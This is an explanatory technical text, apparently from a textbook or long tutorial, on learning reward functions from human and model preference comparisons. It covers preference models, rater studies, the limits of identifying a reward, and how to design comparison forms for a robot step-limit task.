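The formula gives no probability to a tie, since the probabilities of the two choices add up to 1. A tie is usually recorded as half a vote for each run, with the label (0.5, 0.5). In the example, the loss for a tie is 0.81, the average of 0.31 and 1.31. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, so fitting a tie pulls the two scores together. That is reasonable for "equally good" but not for "can't tell", and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dropped the "can't tell" answers from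 their data. There is also no suitable label for two runs that a rater finds incomparable.

The model is also sensitive to careless clicks. If two runs' scores differ by 10, one wrong click adds about 10 to the loss, as much as 32 ordinary votes for the safe run in the example. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time. Either answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, which limits the loss from a wrong click to about 3. Knox and colleagues added such an error rate to their own models, but it didn't improve the fit.

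### Three things the score might measure

The formula works with any score. For a complete run it seems natural to add up the rewards, but raters often see only a few seconds of behaviour, and it is less obvious what they are judging. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return of taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards. Three candidates are:

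```
partial return              Σ r_t
regret                      Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]
change in expected return   Σ r_t + V*(s_end) − V*(s_start)
```

Partial return is the total reward the robot collected during the segment. Regret measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available ones, so lower is better and the score is minus the regret. It is the sum, over the actions the robot took, of the negative of each action's optimal *advantage*, Q\* − V\*. This advantage is zero if the action was the best one available and negative otherwise. Change in expected return is the reward collected during the segment plus the expected return from its end, minus the expected return from its start.

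Most work assumes partial return. In the small-floor example from the beginning, with the same score and no step limit, it can differ sharply from the other two. In clip A, the robot starts on the square just left of the hazard, drives through the hazard and reaches the goal in three moves. In clip B, the robot makes the first three moves of the safe detour and is still seven moves from the goal when the clip ends.

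| | Clip A: through the hazard | Clip B: start of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 7.7 | −0.3 |
| V\* at the start | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| V\* at the end | 0 | 9.3 |
| Change in expected return | −1.4 | 0 |
| Regret | 1.4 | 0 |

Under partial return, a rater picks clip A more than 999 times in 1,000, mostly because it happens to include the arrival. Under either other model, the rater picks clip B with probability 0.80, because every move in clip B was right and one in clip A was a mistake.

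Regret and change in expected return agree here because nothing on this floor happens by chance. The regret of one step is then V\*(s_t) − r_t − V\*(s_{t+1}), and the intermediate values cancel when the steps are summed. If two runs also share a starting state and both continue to the end, the remaining values cancel in the comparison, and all three models give the same probability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this. Its simulated raters compare full trajectories by total reward because, as the paper accepts, totals over short segments don't match human judgment.

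Regret and change in expected return differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one route takes 5 steps along a slippery edge, with an even chance of sliding into a hazard once, and another takes 12 steps with no risk. The edge returns 9.5 if the agent doesn't slide and 7.5 if it does, or 8.5 on average, while the long way returns 8.8. Taking the edge is therefore a mistake with a regret of 0.3, whether or not the agent slides. But a run along the edge without a slide returns 0.7 more than the 8.8 expected from the best route. The modelled probability that a rater prefers this run to the long way is 0.67 using change in expected return and 0.43 using regret.

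For this reason, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) treat the two as separate models in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. If raters reward good outcomes but the program models them as rewarding good decisions, it will infer from the lucky run that the slippery edge is the better choice. The researchers think people can judge either way, depending on their training and the interface.

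### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subjects learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either ended the run. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins earned $1 and roadblocks lost $1. After some practice, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

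Of the 143 subjects, the team discarded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. These were careful raters who had accepted the reward they had been taught, so the results may not apply to ordinary raters.

On preferences held out from the fit, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models assigned a typical recorded answer a probability of about 54 and 56 percent, respectively. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts single choices well. Some of the loss comes from ties, on which no model can get below 0.69. The team deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap between the models is probably smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

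They then fitted the weight on each part of the formula to the data. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight was 0.94 on the end state's value and −0.53 on the start state's value. Under partial return alone, both would be 0, and under regret they would be 1 and −1. The subjects apparently considered what could follow the segment almost as much as the regret model requires, but considered where it had started only about half as much as the model requires.

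Better predictions also led to better policies when labels were scarce. With roughly 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a near-optimal policy for the van. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. Regret takes more computation because V\* and Q\* depend on the reward, which is still being learned. Knox and colleagues approximated them using a set of policies prepared in advance, for a reward with only six adjustable weights, and did not try the method with a deep network.

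The paper's main theoretical result is a proof that assumes unlimited data, with raters who follow the regret model and repeatedly judge every possible pair of segments of some length. A segment has zero regret, the lowest possible, exactly when every move in it is optimal. The optimal moves in every state can therefore be read from the top-ranked segments. Any reward that reproduces the raters' choices has the same segments at the top, so it has the same optimal policies. This holds even if the raters never make an error.

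Partial return has no such guarantee. In one of the counterexamples, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a gamble gives either w or -10 with equal probability. Raters who judge without error by partial return will rank the winning gamble first, the safe action second and the losing gamble last, whether w is 9 or 11. But the gamble is the better action only if w is above 10, and raters who judge by regret would change their answers when w passes that point. The proof shows why such raters would be desirable but not that they exist, which is partly why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues went on to study whether one can train people to follow a chosen model.

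### Raters who don't know the best policy

Regret measures the distance from optimal behaviour, so a rater who judges by it has to know what optimal behaviour looks like. Knox and colleagues list this among their assumptions and expect it to hold less well when raters have little expertise. This is a serious limitation because people often want a learning system for tasks they can't do well themselves.

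Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a rater's false belief can distort the learned reward. In their example, the rater wants a robot to reach treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot driving off the left edge of the grid reappears on the right. The rater therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A program that uses the correct layout, and models the rater as knowing it, can account for this choice only by assigning a large reward to the left edge.

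Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, Σ r_t + V(s_end), where V is the future reward the rater expects from the final state, whether or not that expectation is correct. The program fits V alongside the reward, so V can account for a false belief without distorting the reward. In a test on a five-by-five grid, two simulated raters had the same goal, but one wrongly believed that moving off one edge led to the opposite edge. The program recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Showing only pairs that ended in the same state made V cancel and sped up learning. The simulated raters followed the model exactly, so the test shows that beliefs and goals can be separated in principle, but not that people choose this way.

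Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also object that the optimal policy may be unknown, and assume only that raters can roughly guess how the policy they are watching will continue. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that people imagine a plausible continuation of an unfinished trajectory. The weights from the delivery game, which heavily emphasise the end state, fit these models fairly well. But Knox and colleagues also tried a model that used partial return and the end state's value and ignored the start state's, and it never learned better rewards than the regret model did.

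In practice most programs still fit partial return, and they often work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the total into the same logistic formula. If raters judge by regret, the number fitted for each step is the optimal advantage, which the program then treats as a reward. An agent that maximises it still behaves optimally, because the best move in every state scores exactly 0 and all the others score less.

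The mistake matters once the learned numbers contain errors. If moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns +0.05 per move instead of 0 or less, the robot can repeat those moves forever and never reach its goal. The mistake also matters if someone removes the wall, so that the robot could avoid the hazard in six moves. The learned numbers still give the old ten-move detour a perfect 0 and penalise the move that used to bump into the wall, so the robot has no reason to switch. A reward that penalised only steps and hazards would lead it to the new route.

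### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if the preference model is right, different rewards can predict exactly the same choices. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes that comparisons depend only on differences in reward between trajectories, so its guarantees concern the predicted choice probabilities, not the reward. Someone training a robot needs to know which aspects of the reward left undetermined by comparisons can change what the robot does.

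The most dangerous ambiguity is a constant added to the reward for every step. If raters compare ten-step clips, raising the reward for each step from −0.1 to +0.1 adds 2 to the return of both clips in every pair, so the choice probabilities under partial return stay the same. But the robot now earns more by delaying its arrival, and if there's no time limit it will never arrive. When all runs have the same length, the constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

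This happened in the delivery game. The first 1,437 preferences only compared segments with equal numbers of ordinary moves. Fitting partial return to these alone produced a policy that scored −12.7, where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The regret fit scored 0.999 on the same data. For partial return, Knox and colleagues had to collect extra pairs, including segments that ended early, and fix the reward after the end of a run at zero. This sets the reward's zero point, but it assumes that raters think time after arrival is worth nothing. Many researchers instead force all runs to the same length, and the imitation library stops with an error by default if runs differ in length.

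The scale of the reward is less of a problem. If raters never erred, multiplying all rewards by ten would leave every choice the same, but with Bradley–Terry noise it would change the 0.73 in the example to 0.99995. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons therefore reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, given infinite data and noise of exactly the assumed form. In the gamble above, the error rate would in principle distinguish a prize of 9 from one of 11. But when comparing the prize with the safe action, raters would choose wrongly about once in 8,000 times if the prize were 9 and once in 60,000 if it were 11, so telling the two apart would take more answers than anyone is likely to collect.

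Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it does matter if the designer adds the learned reward to another term. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains the agent on a learned human reward together with a separate task reward. The scale of the learned reward then determines how much the raters' preferences count, and that scale depends on how consistently the raters chose between trajectories.

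Comparisons of whole runs also can't detect a kind of reshaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with 0 for final states, and replace the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With no discounting and Φ = 3 at the charging point P, the robot gets +3 for entering P and −3 for leaving it. Unlike the bonus that kept the robot circling P in the first example, this one cancels on every loop. It also cancels over any full run from the start to the goal, so raters comparing such runs would choose the same way under either reward. The two rewards give different totals for a clip that stops at P. This reshaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, even on a different floor, as long as the discount factor is the same, but it can make learning faster or slower.

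The data don't constrain the reward for transitions that were impossible in the environment the raters saw. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is harmless while the robot stays in that environment. On a floor without the wall, however, the network could assign any reward to driving across the newly opened squares.

### Rewards with a memory

All the models so far give each step a number that ignores what came before, unless the designer adds the step count or a hazard bit to the state. Another option is to let a network work out for itself what to remember. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, keep the Bradley–Terry formula but use the score

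f(σ) = Σ w_t · r̂_t

where r̂_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole segment. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One part reads the segment in order and produces the r̂_t. Another part looks at all the steps together and produces the weights, which add up to 1. The idea behind the weights is that people remember striking moments and don't give every second equal importance.

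Kim and colleagues labelled the training pairs themselves, between 100 and 1,000 for each dataset, and trained agents on existing recordings. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, the average score was 49 with the Preference Transformer, 20 with an ordinary Markov reward and 59 with the benchmark's own reward. In tests with a robot arm, the Preference Transformer's lead over the Markov reward was much smaller, 75 against 73. With 300 labels, their method also trained a one-legged robot to do a double backflip in a single jump, while the Markov reward failed to. This result best supports the need for history, because a step reward without memory can't count rotations.

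They also compared their own answers with those of a scripted rater that adds up the benchmark's reward, and the two often disagreed. In one maze example, the script's total did not reflect the direction the robot was facing, which a person takes into account at once. As in the delivery game, the reward collected within a clip is a poor summary of what people see in it.

The extra flexibility makes the reward harder to inspect. On a small floor, a designer can print a Markov reward for each square and move, and notice if the penalty for a hazard is too small. With a history-dependent reward, the same move can have a different value after each path that leads to it, so there is no simple table to check. Kim and colleagues plot the weights over time and find peaks where the robot turns towards the goal or flips over. The plots are helpful, but they cover only a few selected segments, and a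 peak shows where the network concentrated its weight but not why the rater chose as they did. The agent trains on the r̂_t alone, without the weights, so it maximises a different quantity from the score that the program fitted to the raters' choices.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tries to recover some of the lost clarity by asking raters to give reasons for their choices and training the reward model to predict those reasons too. For a task like the step limit, it is simpler to use the step count and the hazard bit, which let the designer still read the reward as a table. They also avoid a limit of the Preference Transformer, whose memory covers only as many steps as the clips it trained on, so a hazard that the robot entered before that window has no effect on the reward.

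## Collecting comparisons from people and from models

A preference model is a guess about how raters choose, and the designer can make it more accurate by changing what raters see and the question they answer. If a replay leaves out the clock, raters can't prefer a run for arriving in time. If the question is vague, some raters will judge what happened in a clip and others what is likely to happen next, and no single formula will fit all their choices.

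### What the rater sees

Starting both runs from the same state helps because the rater doesn't have to allow for one run's easier start. People in the delivery game did this only partly. When there is a step limit, "the same state" has to include the step count and any earlier hazard. Suppose two clips begin at the start square of the floor where the goal is 20 steps away, one at step 3 and the other at step 14. They look identical at first, but only the first robot can still reach the goal in time.

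Trajectories that start from the same state are easy to produce in a simulator, which can restore any state. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, note that this is much harder with a physical robot, where someone has to put everything back. They trained simulated robot arms, but to stay close to physical conditions they collected one new run per round and never rewound the simulator.

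The replay also has to show everything that should affect the comparison. Nobody can distinguish an arrival at step 29 from one at step 30 by eye, and the robot's body may hide a hazard from the camera. Katkuri and colleagues moved the camera to focus on the object and made the robot arm transparent so it wouldn't block the view.

The rater's screen should show the same information that the reward model receives as input. If raters can see a clock that is missing from the model's input, their labels contain a pattern that the reward can't represent. If only the model receives the clock, raters have to guess when they label behavior near the deadline, and the step count doesn't help the model.

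### Bringing raters closer to the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether an interface can make raters behave more like the preference model a program assumes. All raters first learned the dollar values in the delivery game with the van and the sheep, so the team could calculate how someone who followed each model perfectly would answer any pair. In each experiment, they steered one group towards partial return (the reward collected within the segment) and another towards regret (how far the moves fell short of the best ones), and left a control group alone.

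In the first experiment, the screen showed 39 people the partial return of each segment and 43 people its regret, without any instruction to use the number. Another 42 people saw neither, and the three groups together labelled 4,278 pairs. A further 55 people labelled 2,578 pairs in which one run ended early, since the partial return model needs such pairs to fix the reward's zero point. The experiment can only be a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward.

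The second experiment trained people instead. Each group of ten subjects labelled the same 500 pairs of segments, 50 per subject. The partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far", while the regret group learned to add the most the van could still earn, giving the "biggest possible final score". Because both segments in a pair started from the same state, the one with the higher possible final score also had less regret.

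Each trained subject then practised on 18 pairs from other maps. They labelled six before learning the rule and six afterwards with feedback. Then they read what to avoid and labelled six more, again with feedback. The partial-return group, for example, was told not to pick a van because it might do better later. Sessions with the training took about twice as long as those without it.

The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The researchers had proposed several wordings and chosen these by vote. Each group had nine people and at most 450 labels. The researchers stopped at nine because they couldn't find a tenth subject for the regret group who passed the comprehension test, and the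 pool of available subjects might have changed if they had kept looking.

A revised version of the paper adds an experiment in which people trained in the delivery game and were then tested in a new one, where a spaceship crosses a grid to reach Earth and the rewards have different values. The table gives the share of answers that matched those of someone following the target model without error.

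| Intervention | Partial return: control | Partial return: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Steering people towards partial return worked in all four cases, and every difference was statistically significant. Steering them towards regret worked in only two cases, when the screen showed the number and when people stayed in the game they had trained in.

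Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue affected the results in the new game, since those subjects had to learn two games and a harder calculation. On seven-point scales, the regret group reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2) and less skill at the calculation (4.6 against 6.0). Fatigue is plausible, but training also had less room to help, because untrained people already matched the regret model on 73 percent of pairs in the new game, and training had only brought people to 75 percent in the old one. The controls in the last three rows all matched regret better than partial return, in line with the earlier finding that regret describes people better.

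The statistical tests treat every label as a separate observation, but outside the first experiment only nine or ten people produced the labels in each group, so one or two unusual raters could account for much of a difference.

The exclusions were also uneven. The team dropped anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on a comprehension test or who ever preferred a segment that ended with a sheep, which the last pair always checked. In the training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to think about future earnings may have helped people understand the game, but the remaining groups were not selected equally strictly. In the question experiment, 33 of 60 people failed a check. A budget for labels from online raters should allow for losses on that scale.

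Training also made people more decisive. Out of 500 answers, the control group answered "can't tell" 27 times, the regret group 9 times and the partial-return group 3 times.

### What steering did to the learned policies

For both models, showing the numbers and changing the question each led to near-optimal policies more often for almost every amount of data. Training people towards regret helped too. But training them towards partial return in the delivery game led to poor policies, even though the labels fitted the model much better. Most pairs in that experiment came from random moves, and too few had one run ending early, so the labels couldn't determine the constant that a program can add to every step's reward. The results improved when the team added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early.

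In the new game, the learned policies improved after both kinds of training, even though regret training had not measurably changed how well the labels fitted. The researchers judged the improvements by looking at the curves, without a statistical test. The difference between the policy and label results suggests that ten raters per group are too few for a firm conclusion.

The revision also added a version of the delivery game in which moves could have chance outcomes. There the team tried one question aimed at regret and one aimed at change in expected return, which gives credit for good luck. Neither moved the labels significantly towards its target, and the second moved them significantly towards regret, the model it was supposed to steer people away from. Changing the wording takes the least effort of the three interventions, but a designer can't assume that a question will have its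 intended effect, and should test it on pairs where the candidate models predict different preferences.

### Whether steering is legitimate

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that teaching raters how to answer does not dictate their preferences, because it leaves each rater's reward function alone and changes only how the rater turns it into a choice. Someone who thinks hitting a sheep is terrible still thinks so after the training, and has only learned whether to count what could happen after the clip ends. With or without training, the program has to use some formula to infer the reward function from the choices, so its inference will be wrong if the rater uses a different one.

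They also suggest collecting labels under both instructions, because the two kinds carry different information. Labels based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

This answer is convincing for the experiments, where everyone had learned the same dollar values and the team could check the result against them. It is harder to apply when the raters' values are unknown. Feedback during practice is the risky part, because a trainer must know what each outcome is worth to tell a rater that an answer is wrong. Feedback such as "Wrong, the other run avoided the hazard" teaches the rater how bad a hazard is as well as a rule for choosing. It is safer to practise in an invented game with invented values and collect the real labels elsewhere, though this kind of transfer worked for partial return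 and failed for regret.

Raters in the delivery game were asked how often they agreed that the path their rule picked was the better one. Those trained on partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, and those trained on regret averaged 6.3. So the first group was partly reporting a quantity rather than a preference. That does no harm if the program fits partial return to the answers, since the formula treats the answers as reports of that quantity. But publishing the same labels as a record of which runs people like would be misleading.

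### Reasons and comments

A choice between two trajectories doesn't record the reason for the preference. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, annotators compared two drives by a simulated off-road robot, both with the same start, goal and obstacles. They chose the drive they preferred and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Training the network to predict these reasons as well was meant to make it use the relevant features. The dataset had 350 annotated pairs.

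With the learned reward weighted at 0.1 alongside the ordinary task reward, adding reasons raised the share of successful drives from 66.7 to 73.3 percent. When three annotators compared drives without knowing which policy had produced them, the share of choices favouring the policy rose from 33 to 65 percent. At a weight of 0.2, success rose only from 65.0 to 68.3 percent, but the blind preference rose from 23 to 67 percent.

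Much of the gain from adding reasons may be ordinary protection against overfitting, which takes no rater time. A version without reasons, which only penalised large rewards and sudden jumps between steps, did at least as well on both measures at a weight of 0.1 (75.0 and 68 percent) and much better at 0.2 (81.7 and 82 percent). Combining the reasons with the penalties gave the widest clearance from obstacles but no consistent gain in the blind comparison. Reasons are still useful to the designer, who can read them and discover that raters have misunderstood the task.

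Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, replace the choice altogether. The rater watches one run and makes a comment such as "move farther from the stove". To make use of comments, the program first needs training on pairs of runs with a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first. The sentence expresses no preference at this stage: "move faster" is correct whenever the second run is faster, even if the rater would like the robot to slow down. One network turns each run into a list of numbers φ, another turns the sentence into a list ψ, and training adjusts both so that

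P(the sentence fits the pair) = logistic(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

is high for true descriptions. The formula has the same shape as Bradley–Terry, with a direction of change in place of a reward. When a rater later comments on a run, the program can search a stored set of runs for one that differs from it in the direction of the comment, and it can also use the comments to fit a reward.

In user studies with a real robot, rewards learned from comments got subjective scores 23.9 percent higher on average than rewards learned from pairwise choices, and learning from comments was 11.3 percent more time-efficient. The gain in time is smaller than one might expect from the argument that a choice carries at most one bit, perhaps because people need longer to think of a comment than to click on a choice.

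Comments don't convey the step limit well, because "go faster" gives a direction without a stopping point. A rater may say it about a 31-step run because 29 steps would be enough, but the program may learn that 20 is even better and that saving steps is always worth something. The comment also doesn't show whether the rater would accept a hazard to save time. The rater's choice between a fast, hazardous run and a slow, safe one shows this directly.

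### Language models as raters

Human labels are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to compare the runs. The simplest version passes it a written log. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, did this for a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent earns a point for every step it spends on the goal square. Their prompt explains the moves and the reward, gives a worked example, and lists rules for choosing:

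- If both runs reach the goal, pick the one with more points.
- If only one reaches it, pick that one.
- If neither does, pick the one more likely to do well if the game continued, for instance because it ended closer to the goal.

The model may answer with either run or "Both are equally good".

Four small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did badly, mostly because they miscounted the steps on the goal square. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly with the same prompt. In a sample response, ChatGPT sensibly avoided miscounting by writing a short Python program, which counted 68 steps on the goal in one run and 71 in the other. The task needed little judgement, and when the rules are this complete, an ordinary script can produce the labels more cheaply than a language model.

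Walking robots are a harder case because a good gait has to satisfy several demands at once. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini compare runs of a simulated four-legged robot using its recorded states. They used a separate prompt for each of three criteria: how closely the robot matched the commanded speed, how stable its body was, and how smoothly it moved. They asked each question several times and took the majority answer.

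On 100 pairs, these answers agreed with an expert-written reward 88 percent of the time for speed, 76 percent for stability and 98 percent for smoothness. When a single prompt asked for all three verdicts separately, agreement was 67, 67 and 98 percent, in the same order. When a single prompt asked for one overall verdict, it agreed with the full expert reward 63 percent of the time. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 88 percent for speed, because the overall verdict was measured against a different standard. Still, 63 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options, and splitting the question clearly helped with speed.

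Policies trained only on these labels matched or beat those trained on the expert reward on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. With a single query per ranking instead of repeated queries, learning was slightly slower at first but ended at nearly the same level.

Splitting the question means that somebody has to combine the three answers. Chen and colleagues fitted a score for each criterion and added the scores using hand-set weights: 1.5 for speed, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness (0.25 on stairs and obstacles). The designer therefore still has to set the trade-offs between objectives, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Chen and colleagues report that giving the more influential criteria larger weights is enough. This may be true of walking, but in the robot example a small change in the penalty for a hazard switched the route.

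Their prompt also contains two choices that would be wrong for the step limit. They tell the model that no single moment of poor speed tracking should disqualify a run, but when the task is to reach the goal safely, a single step into a hazard does disqualify it. They also show the model only a sample of evenly spaced states. If the log of a 28-step run kept every fourth state, it would omit a one-step hazard three times out of four, and even a perfect rater would then call the run safe.

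### Labels from images and video

A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text, so it can compare what a camera recorded. Katkuri and colleagues used one, GPT-5.6 Luna, to test whether ranking several images in one request works better than choosing between two. A ranking of five images contains ten pairwise comparisons, and long lists don't tire a model as they do people.

To fit a reward to a ranking, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best option from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three options score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

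```
e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰)  ×  e¹/(e¹ + e⁰)  =  0.67 × 0.73  =  0.49
```

With two options, the formula is exactly Bradley–Terry.

Each method had four groups of images per round. The table gives the average success of the final policies, in percent, over five training runs on each of three robot-arm tasks.

| Labels | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one request each | 89 | 39 | 38 |
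| Pairs, analysis first and then a choice | 92 | 39 | 28 |
| Rankings of three | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of four | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of five | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Ground truth | 86 | 100 | 88 |

On the door task, rankings of every length beat pairs, though rankings of three led by only one point. On the button task, only rankings of four beat pairs, and on the drawer task, none did. The standard errors on the door task range from 13 to 21 points, so the lead of 54 over 39 could easily be due to chance. The team also split the same rankings into pairs and fitted those with Bradley–Terry. The results did not differ significantly from fitting the whole ranking, after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence for longer lists, given that a ranking of five gave the model twenty images per round and the pairs only eight.

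Ranking lists may still save money. With one ranking of three images per round, the method used 182 requests over a training run, compared with 728 for pairs judged with one request each. It averaged 49 percent on the drawer task, but the five runs ranged from 0 to 85 percent.

The gap between the model's labels and the ground truth on the door and button tasks is more worrying than the choice of format. Katkuri and colleagues report that the vision-language models they tried were sensitive to camera position and struggled with scenes involving grasping, which is partly why they used only three tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, produced no successful policy on the task they tried.

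Their method also compares single images. This suits a task involving a drawer, because a picture shows how far the drawer is open. Comparing single images can't work for the step limit, because a picture of the robot on the goal square is the same whether the robot arrived at step 28 or step 31. The picture also doesn't show whether the robot crossed a hazard on the way.

In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a dedicated model that takes a video and a written instruction and scores the video. They needed no human labels because they generated runs of known quality: complete runs from a scripted controller, runs that stopped halfway through the task, and random movement. They also taught the model to prefer a video of the right task over one of another task, and to treat two videos as equal when the instruction matched neither.

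After training on 45 robot-arm tasks, the model agreed with scripted labels on an average of 97.4 percent of pairs from five new tasks. Policies trained on 100 of the model's labels almost always did at least as well as policies trained on scripted labels. With one training method, success at button pressing was 73 percent with scripted labels and 90 percent with the model's, although only about seven labels in 100 differed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward doesn't represent the task accurately. They may be right, but that would also make the 97.4 percent a less reliable measure of the model's accuracy, because it counts every disagreement with that reward as an error.

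They list vague instructions as a source of wrong labels, though in their test, replacing full instructions with short phrases lowered agreement only to 95.8 percent. It seems more telling that agreement stayed at 97.0 percent, the same as with the correct colour, when the instruction named the wrong colour for the object. The researchers count this as good generalisation, and with one drawer in view it does no harm. But it suggests that the model made little use of the colour, which would matter for a robot facing a red and a blue drawer. The training videos differ in how much of the task the robot completed, and the model can't learn from them to mark down a finished task for damage along the way.

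None of these four studies compared its model's labels with labels from people. Agreement with a benchmark's reward is a poor substitute for this comparison, since Kim and colleagues often disagreed with a scripted rater that used such a reward.

### A form for the step limit

The instruction with the two deadlines settles many pairs by itself. A script can label those. Raters are more useful for the pairs that it leaves open, such as an unsafe trip to the goal against a safe one that arrives late, or a subgoal trip that crosses a hazard. A form for such a pair might look like this:

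```
TASK: Reach the goal safely in under 30 steps.
      Failing that, reach the subgoal in under 20.

                    RUN A               RUN B
                    [replay]            [replay]
Started at          step 0              step 0
Arrived             goal, step 27       goal, step 31
Hazards entered     1 (at step 12)      none

1. Which run carried out the task better?
   ( ) Run A
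   ( ) Run B
   ( ) They are equally good
   ( ) I can't rank one against the other
   ( ) I couldn't see enough to judge

2. What decided it? Tick all that apply.
   [ ] where the robot ended up
   [ ] whether it arrived in time
   [ ] how early it arrived
   [ ] hazards
   [ ] something else: ____________
```

The simulator fills in the step counts and hazards, so the rater doesn't have to count. Both runs start from the same square at the same step, and the form places them left and right at random. The replays continue until the agent arrives or time runs out. Partial return and regret agree on such pairs unless chance affects the runs, so the question can be worded without favoring either.

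The program treats only "equally good" as a tie in the fit. It leaves out the last two answers, but the designer should track how often raters give them. Many reports of not seeing enough mean the display needs work. If raters often can't rank a certain kind of pair, the instruction probably has a gap. The designer should close it or deliberately leave those runs unranked.

The second question is mainly meant to catch misreadings. A rater who prefers arrival at step 21 to arrival at step 28 and ticks "how early it arrived" is following a rule that isn't in the instruction, and a reward fitted to many such answers will favor earlier arrival.

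Before the real pairs, raters can practise on about six pairs whose answers follow from the instruction, including an arrival at step 29 against one at step 30, and get feedback on each. Another such pair near the end can serve as an attention check. Raters should get no feedback on pairs that the instruction leaves open, and their answers to those pairs should not be used to exclude them, because dropping raters who disagree would discard the judgements the form is meant to collect.

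A language model can fill in the same form if it gets the complete counts rather than a sample of states. The designer can check the model's answers on the settled pairs against the script. The only standard for the open pairs is what people choose, so someone still has to label a sample of them by hand before relying on the model for the rest.

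## Choosing which pairs to compare, and how many

Someone also has to choose which pairs to compare. Each answer carries at most one bit, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Most pairs yield much less than a bit, and some yield no information.

### Finding a deadline in five questions

Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and the subgoal is 10, as on the floor described earlier, but the instruction is just "reach the goal in time" and only the rater knows the limit. The designer knows that the rater prefers an on-time trip to the goal over a direct trip to the subgoal, and a direct trip to the subgoal over a late trip to the goal. The latest acceptable arrival could be any step from 20 to 51, which gives 32 possibilities, or five bits. In this example, it is step 29.

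Early in training, most random pairs will contain two failed runs, such as one robot circling in a corner and another bumping into a wall. If nine runs in ten end in the bottom tier, 81% of pairs will be like this. The ordering doesn't rank the two runs in such a pair, and if the rater has to pick one anyway, the program learns nothing about the limit. Most of the other pairs compare a success with aimless wandering, and after a few such labels the program can predict the rest.

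The obvious way to test the 30-step boundary is to compare a run that arrives at step 29 with one that arrives at step 30. If the limit is 29, the rater picks the earlier run. Under the other 31 possibilities, both runs are in the same tier, so the rater has no reason to prefer either.

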